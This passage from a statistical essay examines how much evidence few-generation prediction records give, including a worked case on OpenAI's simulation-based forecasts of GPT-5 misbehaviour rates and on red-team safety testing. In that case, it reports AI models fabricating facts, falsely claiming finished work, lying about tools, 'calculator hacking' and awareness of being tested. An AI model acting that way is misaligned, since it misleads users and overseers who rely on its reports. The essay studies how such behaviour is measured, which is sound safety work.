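For the record with 9, 8 and 4 hits and a hypothesised rate of 50%, the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, and their sum is 0.6. The eight possible sums are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.8. Two of them are at least 0.6, so the p-value is 0.25. The wild bootstrap would give the same p-value, because reversing signs does not change the squared differences, so the t statistic rises and falls with the sum. Cai, Canay, Kim and Shaikh (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, prove in general that dividing by a standard error makes no difference to this test.

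The observed combination of signs is always one of the 2^G possible combinations, so a one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/2^G. A two-sided test ignores the sign of the sum, which leaves 2^(G − 1) distinct values, as Lau points out. Its minimum p-value is therefore twice as large, 1/2^(G − 1).

| Generations | Lowest one-sided p-value | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
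| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

A record therefore needs at least five generations for a one-sided test to reach significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and six for a two-sided test. Cai and colleagues recommend the test for as few as five clusters, but with five, a two-sided version can reach significance only at a looser threshold, such as 0.10. The number of predictions per generation does not affect these minimums.

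By the same reasoning, the range from the lowest generation average to the highest is a 75% interval for three generations (here, 40% to 90%) and a 97% interval for six. This method can't give a 95% interval from three generations, because the test can't reject any hit rate at the 5% level.

These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that a generation's hit rate is as likely to be a given distance above the true average as below it. Hit rates near 100% violate this. Suppose 88% of generations have a hit rate of 97%, and the rest, in which something unexpected goes wrong, have 40%. The average is about 90%, and three generations will all be above it 68% of the time, a figure that would be 12.5% under the test's assumption. The t interval is unreliable for the same reason.

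The sign test also assumes that generations are independent. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) shows that positive correlation between clusters, or drawing their boundaries in the wrong place, makes the test reject true hypotheses too often. If five generations have normally distributed deviations with a correlation of 0.4, a plausible level given shared ancestry, all five will be above the true average 13% of the time, more than four times the 3.1% expected under independence. For three generations, the probability is 22% instead of 12.5%.

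Sign-flip tests are better suited to comparing two forecasting methods on the same questions, because the differences between their scores are more likely to be symmetric if neither method is better. OpenAI's forecasters used one in their work on the GPT-5 series. If both methods forecast all six generations, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.016. If each method forecasts three different generations, the analyst has to pair them up, which leaves three pairs and a minimum of 0.125. The result may also depend on the pairing. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) describes this problem in a similar procedure. If the forecaster randomly assigned three generations to each method, a test based on the 20 possible assignments can reach 0.05.

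### A perfect record

Any method that calculates an interval from the spread of results fails on a record of 30 hits in three generations of ten predictions each. Every generation has a hit rate of 100%, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. It is more useful to ask how high the true failure rate, the long-run share of misses, could be without making such a record implausible. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would occur 5% of the time.

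If the predictions are independent and the failure rate is q, the probability of 30 hits is (1 − q)³⁰. This equals 0.05 when q is 9.5%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If each of the three generations counts as only one trial, the probability is (1 − q)³, and the bound is 63%.

The *beta-binomial model* covers the cases in between. It gives each generation its own hit rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Once a generation's rate is fixed, its results are independent, but each hit is evidence that the generation has a high rate and so makes the next hit more likely. If M stands for (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability of a hit after j hits in the same generation is

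[(1 − q)M + j] / (M + j).

Multiplying these probabilities for j from 0 to 9 gives the probability that all ten predictions about one generation come true. At ρ = 0.3 and a failure rate of about 22%, the first prediction has a 78% chance of coming true. If all earlier predictions came true, the chance is 85% for the second and 96% for the tenth. All ten come true 37% of the time, and all thirty predictions about three generations come true 5% of the time, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%.

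An apparent shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials. At ρ = 0.3 the record counts as 8.1 trials, and (1 − q)^8.1 equals 0.05 when q is 31%.

| ρ | Upper bound, beta-binomial | Upper bound, n_eff in the independent formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 42% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% |

The two methods differ because n_eff matches the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of a record with no misses. At a failure rate of 22%, 8.1 independent trials would all succeed 14% of the time, but under the beta-binomial model 30 clustered predictions would all succeed only 5% of the time. In calculating the bound, the perfect record is therefore equivalent to about 12 independent hits.

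Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same distinction for safety tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour and often observe none. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. At any given harm rate, observing no harmful behaviour is therefore more likely than it would be with the same number of independent prompts, and so is weaker evidence of safety. Kaur calls using n_eff in a binomial formula a rough heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial. The exact interval for independent trials also requires a whole number of trials, which n_eff rarely is. Kaur therefore recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual counts and a second interval that models the clustering.

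An example in the same paper shows how easily readers can lose track of the unit. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt. It did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

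The beta-binomial model has its own weakness, because ρ does not determine the shape of the distribution. Two other models with ρ = 0.3 give bounds of 16% and 34% for the same 30 hits. In the first, used earlier for likelihood ratios, a common factor decides all ten results with probability 0.3, and the results are otherwise independent. In the second, some generations are perfectly predictable and the rest all have the same lower hit rate.

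Extra predictions also affect the bounds from these models differently. With 100 hits per generation instead of ten, the beta-binomial bound falls to about 11%, because a beta distribution gives no weight to a hit rate of exactly 100%, and a longer run of hits keeps making high failure rates less plausible. In the model where some generations are perfectly predictable, the bound stays at 34%, because the extra hits show that these three generations were easy but not how often a hard one comes along. This second model seems closer to the worry people have about AI forecasts, that a theory may work well until a generation breaks the pattern. A careful forecaster would quote the 34% as well as the 22%.

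### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the spread between generations along with the average hit rate. In a simple version, each generation's true hit rate comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The observed hit rate differs from the true one by chance, with variance s². Before seeing the results, the analyst states a probability distribution for μ and τ, called a prior, and then updates it with the record.

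For the record with 9, 8 and 4 hits, s² is the variation within generations divided by ten, or 0.018. If all values of μ are equally plausible beforehand, the likelihood of a given τ, which measures how well it fits the record, is proportional to

(1/v) × exp(−0.07/v), where v = τ² + s².

| Spread between generations, τ | Likelihood, relative to the best value | 95% interval for μ at that spread |
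|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 55% to 85% |
| 10 points | 0.56 | 51% to 89% |
| 20 points | 0.98 | 43% to 97% |
| 30 points | 0.92 | 33% to 100% |
| 50 points | 0.55 | 11% to 100% |

The record fits a spread of 10 points between generations about as well as a spread of 50, the largest standard deviation a hit rate can have. The interval therefore depends mostly on the prior for this spread, τ. Suppose one analyst thinks generations are much alike and uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 10 points, which has an average of 8. Another uses a uniform prior from 0 to 50 points, which has an average of 25. The record raises these averages only slightly, to 11 and 27 points. The analysts' 95% intervals for the average hit rate are 49% to 91% and 31% to 100%.

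Both intervals are narrower than the one from the t distribution, whose lower end was 4%. The extra precision comes from the priors. The t interval in effect allows any spread, while even the second analyst rules out spreads above 50 points. The gain from ruling these out is legitimate because hit rates can't vary that much. The first analyst's further gain depends on a belief about AI generations that we can barely test with the record.

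More generations would quickly reduce the influence of the prior. If twelve generations had the same observed spread, the likelihoods of 10 and 50 points would both fall to about 4% of the maximum, and analysts with moderately different priors would reach similar conclusions.

The prior matters even more when the record is perfect. In the beta-binomial version, the prior assigns weights to different values of ρ, and so to the different rows of the earlier table of bounds. If all average failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of 30 hits in a row is 1/31 when ρ is 0 and 1/4 when ρ is 1, because the record then amounts to only three draws. A perfect record therefore shifts belief towards high values of ρ.

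With three generations, a prior on the spread needs a justification, such as how much hit rates varied in the forecaster's older records or in other people's records for the same developer. The forecaster should state the prior before the results arrive and show the interval under at least one less favourable prior. The same model can also give a probability for a new generation, which depends even more directly on τ.

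### Learning from few generations

Someone might object that these corrections are too strict. Three generations can never produce a p-value below 0.125, and an interval around 21 hits out of 30 extends from 4% to 100%. It may seem to follow that nobody could learn anything from the first few generations of a technology, yet people clearly do learn from a handful of cases.

The minimum of 0.125 applies to only one test, which assumes very little. An analyst who assumes normality can conclude much more from consistent results. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 predictions about each of three generations and the hit rates are 88%, 90% and 92%. The t interval is 85% to 95%, and the one-sided p-value against a hit rate of 50% is 0.0004. The earlier interval was wide mainly because one generation scored 40%, and readers should be unsure about a record that includes such a failure.

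A result can also be useful without passing a 5% threshold. The earlier likelihood ratio of 5.8, for three generations counted as one trial each, would move someone from 50% to 85% confidence in the theory.

Sharper predictions provide far more evidence per trial. Kaur measures the value of a safety test by how differently it turns out for safe and unsafe models. If a test provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single run that finds no harm multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. With ordinary prompts that provoke harm 0.1% of the time in unsafe models and 0.05% in safe ones, it would take about 4,400 prompts without harm to match that result. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as only one trial if each is based on the last response, but one trial may be enough if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models.

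The same is true of predictions. If the theory gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and the rival gives it 0.1, one such prediction for each of three generations, all correct, yields a combined likelihood ratio of 729. Thirty safer predictions about those generations could easily yield a lower ratio. It is hard, though, to show that a serious rival would have given the outcome only 0.1. If its supporters would have said 0.85, the combined ratio is 1.2. Kaur notes that developers almost never report the corresponding figures for their safety tests, and forecasters seldom write down what their opponents expect.

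The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. In Kaur's framework, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Three generations of ordinary successes fall well short of that, but three bold predictions that came true would be enough if the generations were independent. A researcher choosing which theory to work on next could reasonably act on a factor of 5.8.

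## A worked case: OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI published enough detail about its forecasts of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 models for outsiders to count them in several ways. The study by Williams and colleagues, introduced earlier for its large miss on calculator hacking, contains 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. The number of trials these provide depends heavily on the claim being tested, and one important claim has only one trial.

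### How the researchers made the forecasts

In deployment simulation, the new model rewrites replies in an earlier model's conversations, and the rate of misbehaviour in the rewritten replies is the forecast. The automated graders checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and the other nine concern dishonesty and similar problems, such as fabricating facts or claiming to have finished work that is not done.

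The study used about 200,000 conversations from each of the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so GPT-5.2 is the predecessor of GPT-5.4. The four models therefore give three transitions between releases, or 60 category–release pairs across 20 categories.

The researchers made only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes. They made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, after both models had been in use for some time. A simulation leaves less room for hindsight than human judgement, but known results can still influence choices about the pipeline. If only predictions fixed before anyone saw the outcome count, this record covers a single release.

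The researchers registered their forecasts and tests on March 6, 2026, which they say was before the release. But OpenAI dated the system card March 5, and the measurement window, which was due to open seven days after release, began on March 12. Either way, the researchers registered before any of the outcomes existed. On April 20, after the window had closed but before they had seen the results, they registered new forecasts from a more realistic pipeline. They first looked at the results on April 21, then found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts.

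The researchers registered two rival methods, one of which repeats the previous release's rates. The other uses OpenAI's benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts, which covers nine of the categories. For each of these categories, the researchers fitted a line relating benchmark failures to actual rates in the three earlier models, and used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. They scored every forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, and compared methods with a one-sided sign-flip test across categories.

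| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | p-value against previous rates | p-value against benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, improved pipeline | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final figures do not support the main hypothesis, that simulation beats the previous release's rates. The result against the benchmark is just below the usual threshold, but the researchers caution against calling it confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The benchmark was also weak in places. GPT-5.4 had no failures on its prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. This category accounts for more than a third of the simulation's net advantage.

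A third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour above about three cases per 100,000 replies, and an audit found none. The only new type the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the series is calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. Their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it, but this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour.

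### What the high correlation measures

Across the 60 pairs, the forecast and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst error roughly ten times larger.

A correlation this high is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some behaviours are far more common than others. After GPT-5.4's release, graders found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and awareness of being tested in 2.2, a ratio of about 150. Any method that predicts higher rates for common behaviours than for rare ones will produce a high correlation. On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's final forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The average error, as a geometric mean, is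 a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories.

Predicting *changes* is a harder test. The changes that the simulation implied for GPT-5.4, relative to GPT-5.2's actual rates, have a correlation of only 0.39 with the changes that occurred, or 0.73 if calculator hacking is excluded. The simulation forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Repeating the old rate would have been too low by a factor of 3.2.

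The 0.73 suggests that the simulation contains real information about change, but it is probably too high. The forecast and actual changes are both calculated from the same measured rate for GPT-5.2, so if that rate was too low by chance, both will appear to rise. This matters most for rare behaviours such as extremism, where a few cases can double the measured rate.

### Recounting the 27 directions

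Williams and colleagues also published a table showing whether the rate rose or fell in each of the nine categories the benchmark covers. To predict the direction, they compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so that errors in the pipeline would affect both.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | up, right | down, right | up, right | 3 |
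| Hate | up, right | down, right | up, right | 3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | up, right | down, right | up, right | 3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | down, right | down, right | down, right | 3 |
| Harassment | up, right | down, right | down, wrong | 2 |
| Violence | up, right | down, wrong | up, right | 2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | down, right | down, wrong | down, right | 2 |
| Self-harm | up, wrong | down, right | down, right | 2 |
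| Sexual content | up, wrong | down, wrong | down, wrong | 0 |
| **Correct** | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

The simulation was right 20 times out of 27, or 74%. Each prediction belongs to both a release and a category, so ρ can be estimated with the predictions clustered either way.

Grouping by release gives a ρ of about −0.10, because the numbers of correct predictions (7, 6 and 7) are closer together than chance would usually make them. Releases may still matter, because with only three of them the 95% interval for ρ extends up to about 0.4. At that value, the 27 predictions would count as only 6.5 independent ones.

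Grouping by category gives a ρ of 0.27, because the simulation was always right about four categories and always wrong about sexual content. The design effect is 1.5, so the 27 predictions count as about 17. The estimate of ρ is uncertain here too, with an interval from below zero to about 0.7.

The two groupings also give different intervals for the hit rate. A t interval over the three releases runs from 58% to 90%, almost the same as the interval from treating all 27 predictions as independent. It is this narrow only because the three releases happened to have nearly equal hit rates. A t interval over the nine categories runs from 49% to 99%, which includes 50%, so by this method the record does not quite rule out chance.

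The strongest pattern in this table is that some behaviours seem consistently easy or hard for the simulation to predict, whichever model is being tested. Clustering by release would miss this pattern. A fourth release would not fully solve the problem, since it would test the same nine behaviours again.

The repeated misses on sexual content may have had several causes. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.8 per 100,000 in the forecast of its release, but 100.3 when the same model later served as the starting point for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 88.7. The model had not changed, so the difference must come mainly from what users asked or from changes to the pipeline. The pattern was the same for violent wrongdoing, where the simulated rate rose from 6.2 to 26.2 and the actual rate was 24.9. A shift in users' requests can therefore produce several misses for one release, even if the simulation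 describes the model well.

Rates can also change without a new model. The researchers found that, in the median category, rates varied more within a single deployment than between neighbouring releases. The direction of some changes between releases was therefore close to arbitrary. Self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 at one release and violence rose from 11.3 to 11.4 at another, and the simulation got both directions wrong.

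### Nine predictions that resemble one

All nine of the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.2 were falls. Across the three releases, it predicted 11 rises and 16 falls. If these had been assigned at random, one of the releases would have received nine falls less than 1% of the time. The simulation had in effect predicted that GPT-5.2 would misbehave less in general. It got six of the nine right, the same score a forecaster would have got by predicting only a general fall.

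The following estimates of ρ show where the dependence lies:

| What the 27 entries record | ρ by release | ρ by category |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Actual direction | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Whether the prediction was right | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| Whether the forecast beat the old rate | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Predicted directions clustered strongly by release, but actual directions did not, since five, three and six of the nine rates rose across the three releases. The uniform forecast for GPT-5.2 was therefore partly right. If most rates had risen together, nearly all nine predictions would have failed at once. A low ρ among hits therefore does not rule out a risk that predictions will fail together.

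The last row of the table uses the same 27 forecasts but a different scoring rule. A forecast counts as a success if it was closer in ratio to the new release's rate than the previous release's rate was. The simulation's forecasts succeeded in eight of nine categories for GPT-5.1, three for GPT-5.2 and seven for GPT-5.4. Under this rule, results do cluster by release, so the 27 comparisons count as about nine independent ones.

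One reason may be how much behaviour changed. The median rate changed by a factor of 1.8 with GPT-5.1, 1.3 with GPT-5.2 and 1.4 with GPT-5.4. When little changes, a forecast that repeats the old rates is hard to beat. The amount of change is a property of the release and affects every category's comparison, so the number of releases is the relevant sample size for judging whether simulation is worth the effort, even though the directions suggest that categories matter more.

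### Selecting the impressive rows

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That is 12 of 13, counting only the rows where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI has a good reason to look at these rows, because large changes matter most and small ones are often noise, but nobody can identify them before release.

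A decision-maker could instead select the rows where the simulation *predicted* a change that large. The published rates give 12 such rows, and the prediction was correct in ten of them. Both misses were for GPT-5.2, where one of three predictions was correct, compared with all five for GPT-5.1 and all four for GPT-5.4.

Extremism and hate, two of the seven categories, also make up six of OpenAI's 13 rows. Both went up, down and up again, so they may be two measures of one tendency. GPT-5's actual rate of extremism was about one in a million messages, and OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000.

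The simulation predicted 20 of the 27 directions correctly and the benchmark predicted 16, but the simulation's advantage is less clear than these totals suggest. Extremism accounts for three of the four-point difference. Every model passed every benchmark prompt in that category, so the benchmark predicted no change and was counted as wrong. In the other eight categories, the simulation was right 17 times and the benchmark 16 times. The simulation's lead was three in the first release, one in the second and zero in the third. A one-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.25 whether the unit is the category or the release.

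A simpler rule, predicting that each rate would reverse its last movement, would have been right 11 times out of 18 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 13 for the simulation. Many rates rose with one release and fell with the next, as happens when measurements fluctuate around a stable level. The comparison is not a fair one, because such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results. Still, it shows that some of the 20 correct directions required little knowledge of the new model.

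### What the tests across categories can establish

The official tests treat each category as one trial, so the test against previous rates seems to have 20. In practice it has far fewer, because the scoring rule gives much more weight to common behaviours. If the true rate is θ and the forecast is r times as large, the extra loss per reply is approximately

θ(r − 1 − ln r).

The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5, and the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5. The second error still carries about 40 times the penalty, because fabricated facts are about 70 times as common.

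Let dᵢ be the difference in loss between the two methods in category i. One measure of how many categories matter is

(Σ|dᵢ|)² / Σdᵢ²,

which equals 20 if all the differences are the same size and 1 if a single category accounts for everything. For the test against previous rates, it is 4.3. Three categories contribute 81% of the total absolute difference:

- For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207, up from 65. This was its best result.
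- For fabricated facts, it forecast 127 when the rate was 322, and the old rate of 268 was much closer.
- Calculator hacking was the 21-fold miss.

The first two nearly cancel each other out, so calculator hacking largely determines the sign of the average. The other 17 categories hardly affect the p-value. The test against the benchmark has the same problem, since its nine categories are equivalent to only about four effective ones.

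The correction to the registered analysis shows how fragile this makes the result. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a poor forecast and put the simulation ahead on average. Correcting this number alone put the old rates ahead on average and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

Williams and colleagues chose this scoring rule because it matches how they sampled replies, although they say they care more about errors as ratios. On that scale the categories count more evenly, and the average errors of 1.75 and 1.80 again hardly differ, so the main conclusion holds under both scoring rules.

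A test across categories is a reasonable way to check whether one method forecast GPT-5.4 better than another on behaviours like these. But it assumes that the signs of the categories' differences are independent, which is doubtful. Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low and seven too high, and on average the forecasts were too low by a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts for eight of the 11 types of disallowed content were too low. Errors mostly in one direction suggest a common cause, in which case even 20 equally weighted categories would count as fewer than 20 independent trials.

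The test does not measure how the methods would compare on another release. A new model might bring a new misbehaviour, attract different users or come with tools that the simulation reproduces badly, and each of these would affect many categories together. All 20 differences come from one draw of such events. Even a sign-flip test using all three releases could not give a one-sided p-value below 0.125, by the minimum derived earlier.

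The simulation's failure to beat GPT-5.2's rates is a single result about a single release, and for GPT-5.1 the simulation beat the old rates in eight of nine categories. The record is too small to show whether simulation is better than repeating old rates.

### How many generations the record contains

The four models in the study may not even represent several generations. OpenAI has not disclosed their base models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does not name one for the next release either. If the whole GPT-5 series shares one base, the record covers three transitions between releases but none between generations. It then supports claims about how later training changes behaviour, but not about whether the method works across a new pretraining run. If the base changed once within the series, the record covers one transition between generations.

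The comparisons also overlap, because GPT-5.1 is the new model in the first step and the old one in the second. An error in measuring its rates therefore affects both. The same problem arises in another experiment, where the researchers replaced OpenAI's private conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These simulations were right 63.9% of the time about which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less. Three models form three pairs, but the differences in two pairs determine the difference in the third. In a companion study, OpenAI used five models, including the older o3. These form ten pairs but have only four independent differences.

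One language model graded everything, so its weaknesses affect the whole record. Fabricated facts are a particular concern because that category has the most influence on the main test. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives in this category, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the category's grader as less precise. If the grader's mistakes affect simulated and real replies differently, they could determine the result of the comparison between methods.

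OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, but says a fair check of them was not feasible because it had changed the pipeline so much by July. GPT-5.5 therefore did not give the record a second release with forecasts that were fixed in advance and could be fairly checked. The harassment forecasts show the scale of the change. The April forecast for GPT-5.5 was about 56 cases per 100,000 replies, while the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, even though the new simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

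The July card includes a check of the new pipeline, in which OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the result with the actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check measures how realistic the simulation is, but not how much changes in what users ask would affect a forecast. OpenAI has since improved the pipeline, so the 60 earlier forecasts tested a method it no longer uses in the same form.

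The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol included a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. The earlier simulations had got the direction of change wrong for this category all three times. OpenAI marked changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would be marked significant by chance even if nothing had changed. Checking these forecasts against actual rates would add one release to the record, provided the pipeline stays comparable.

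Simulations of coding work cover many tasks but few models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal tasks and reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. The number of misalignment categories rose from 6 to 11. For tasks like these, judged by this monitor, a difference in flags this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 54,218 tasks concern one new release, so they can test whether simulations predict a new model's behaviour only for that release, and only after someone compares the forecast with what the model did in use.

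## What a record says about the next generation

People usually consult a prediction record to learn whether the forecaster's predictions will hold for the next model. The intervals in the earlier sections, however, are mostly for the average hit rate across generations. The next generation's hit rate could be far from that average, even if the average were known exactly.

### The average and the next case

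Suppose a forecaster uses the average of G generations, with m predictions each, to forecast the hit rate of one more. With σ² and ρ as before, hit rates vary between generations with a variance of ρσ², and the variance of the forecast's error is

ρσ² + (σ²/Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term is the variance between generations, which doesn't depend on the size of the record, and the second is the variance of the average, which shrinks as the record grows. The table shows the square roots of these variances for an average hit rate of 70% and a ρ of 0.3.

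| Record | Standard error of the average | Typical error for the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 generations, 10 predictions each | 16 points | 30 points |
| 3 generations, 1,000 predictions each | 15 points | 29 points |
| 30 generations, 10 predictions each | 5 points | 26 points |
| Unlimited generations | 0 | 25 points |

A *prediction interval* allows for both terms. The version most common in medicine comes from Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, who wanted to predict the effect of a treatment in a new study from the effects in earlier ones. With generations in place of studies, it is

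average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where τ² is the estimated variance between generations, SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from Student's distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom. For three generations and a 95% interval, t is 12.7.

If all generations have the same number of predictions, we can use a simpler interval for the next observed hit rate. It is √(G + 1) times as wide as the t interval for the average, so with three generations it is twice as wide. For the earlier record with hit rates of 88%, 90% and 92%, the interval for the average was 85% to 95%, and the interval for the next generation is 80% to 100%. For the record with 9, 8 and 4 hits out of ten, the interval for the next generation includes every possible hit rate.

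A conclusion about an average effect may not hold for a new study. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder than others to switch between tasks. The probability of a positive effect was 99.9% for the average but 95% for a new study, and the interval for a new study extended below zero.

With few cases, even a correct prediction interval is hard to interpret. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated many sets of studies and calculated how much of the true range of effects each interval covered. The best method's intervals covered 95% of the range on average. But with five very different studies, 60% of them covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. The 95% figure therefore describes how the method performs over many records,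 and tells readers much less about the one interval a forecaster publishes.

### The rule of succession at two levels

A perfect record shows no spread between generations, so it needs another approach. The oldest is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It begins with a uniform prior, which treats every long-run hit rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n hits in a row is pⁿ, so after n hits the belief in each value of p is proportional to pⁿ. The chance of another hit is the average of p under that belief:

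∫pⁿ⁺¹dp / ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The chance that the next prediction misses is therefore 1/(n + 2). For a record of 30 hits, ten about each of three generations, this is 1/32, or about 3%, if the unit is the prediction. If the unit is the generation, and a success is a generation with no misses, the record has three successes. The chance that the next generation has at least one miss is then 1/5. By the same rule, the chance that the next four generations all have no misses is 1/2.

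The two figures refer to different events, so comparing them directly is misleading. The 1/32 chance of a miss applies to one prediction, but the next generation will have ten. If results are independent given p, the chance that all ten come true after 30 hits is 31/41. The chance of at least one miss is therefore 24%, slightly higher than the 20% from counting generations. More predictions would not have helped much. With 100 per generation and 300 hits, the chance of at least one miss in the next generation is 25%.

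A flawed generation would be much worse if its predictions all come true or fail together than if their results are independent. With independent results, a flawed generation will probably have one or two misses, and the chance that six or more of the ten predictions fail is about 1 in 21,000. If they all come true or fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 5.

The uniform prior is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before the record began. Other priors give different results, especially when there are only three trials:

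| Prior belief | Miss after 30 hits | Next generation not clean, after 3 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.1% | 20% |
| Jeffreys, worth half a success and half a failure | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Optimistic, worth nine successes and one failure | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Sceptical, worth one success and three failures | 8.8% | 43% |
| Even odds that the theory never fails, otherwise uniform | 0.1% | 4% |

Using a uniform prior at both levels is also inconsistent unless predictions about a generation always agree. If they are independent given p, a uniform prior for single predictions gives a first generation with ten predictions a 1/11 chance of being clean, while a uniform prior for generations makes that chance 1/2 regardless of the number of predictions. The 1/5 figure is a useful rough warning about how little three cases can establish, but it shouldn't be used in a decision without some thought about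 the prior.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) apply the rule to a software company whose development method has produced a highly reliable product every time. They conclude that, with the usual small number of products, the next one still has a significant chance of falling short. They think the calculation is probably optimistic because it assumes that successive products are alike. Starting with strong confidence in the method would avoid this result, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the evidence for most methods justifies such confidence.

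### When most predictions fail together

Two forecasters can have the same expected hit rate but very different risks of getting many predictions wrong in a single generation. Suppose each makes ten predictions about the next model and expects nine to come true. The table uses the beta-binomial model from the section on intervals and varies only ρ.

| ρ | All ten come true | Six or more fail |
|---|---|---|
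| 0 | 35% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 makes a generation in which most predictions fail about 300 times as likely, and a perfect generation nearly twice as likely. A forecaster whose results cluster will therefore usually have the more impressive record. Three perfect generations in a row happen 26% of the time when ρ is 0.3, compared with 4% when results are independent. A reader who sees 30 hits out of 30 can't conclude that the risk of a joint failure is low.

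Whether this matters depends on how people use the predictions. If each miss does the same harm regardless of the others, the average hit rate is enough, since every row of the table has one expected miss. But suppose a developer has ten safeguards and predicts that each will work on the next model. One failure may be harmless because the other nine make up for it, but six failures at once may leave nothing to prevent an accident, so the developer needs to know the last column of the table.

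Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer through redundancy. Separate teams write their own versions of a program, and the system compares the outputs so that one version's mistake does no harm. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder than others. If version A fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so version B is more likely to fail on it too. A new AI model could likewise be difficult for every safeguard at once, even if different people designed them.

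### Whether the next generation belongs with the others

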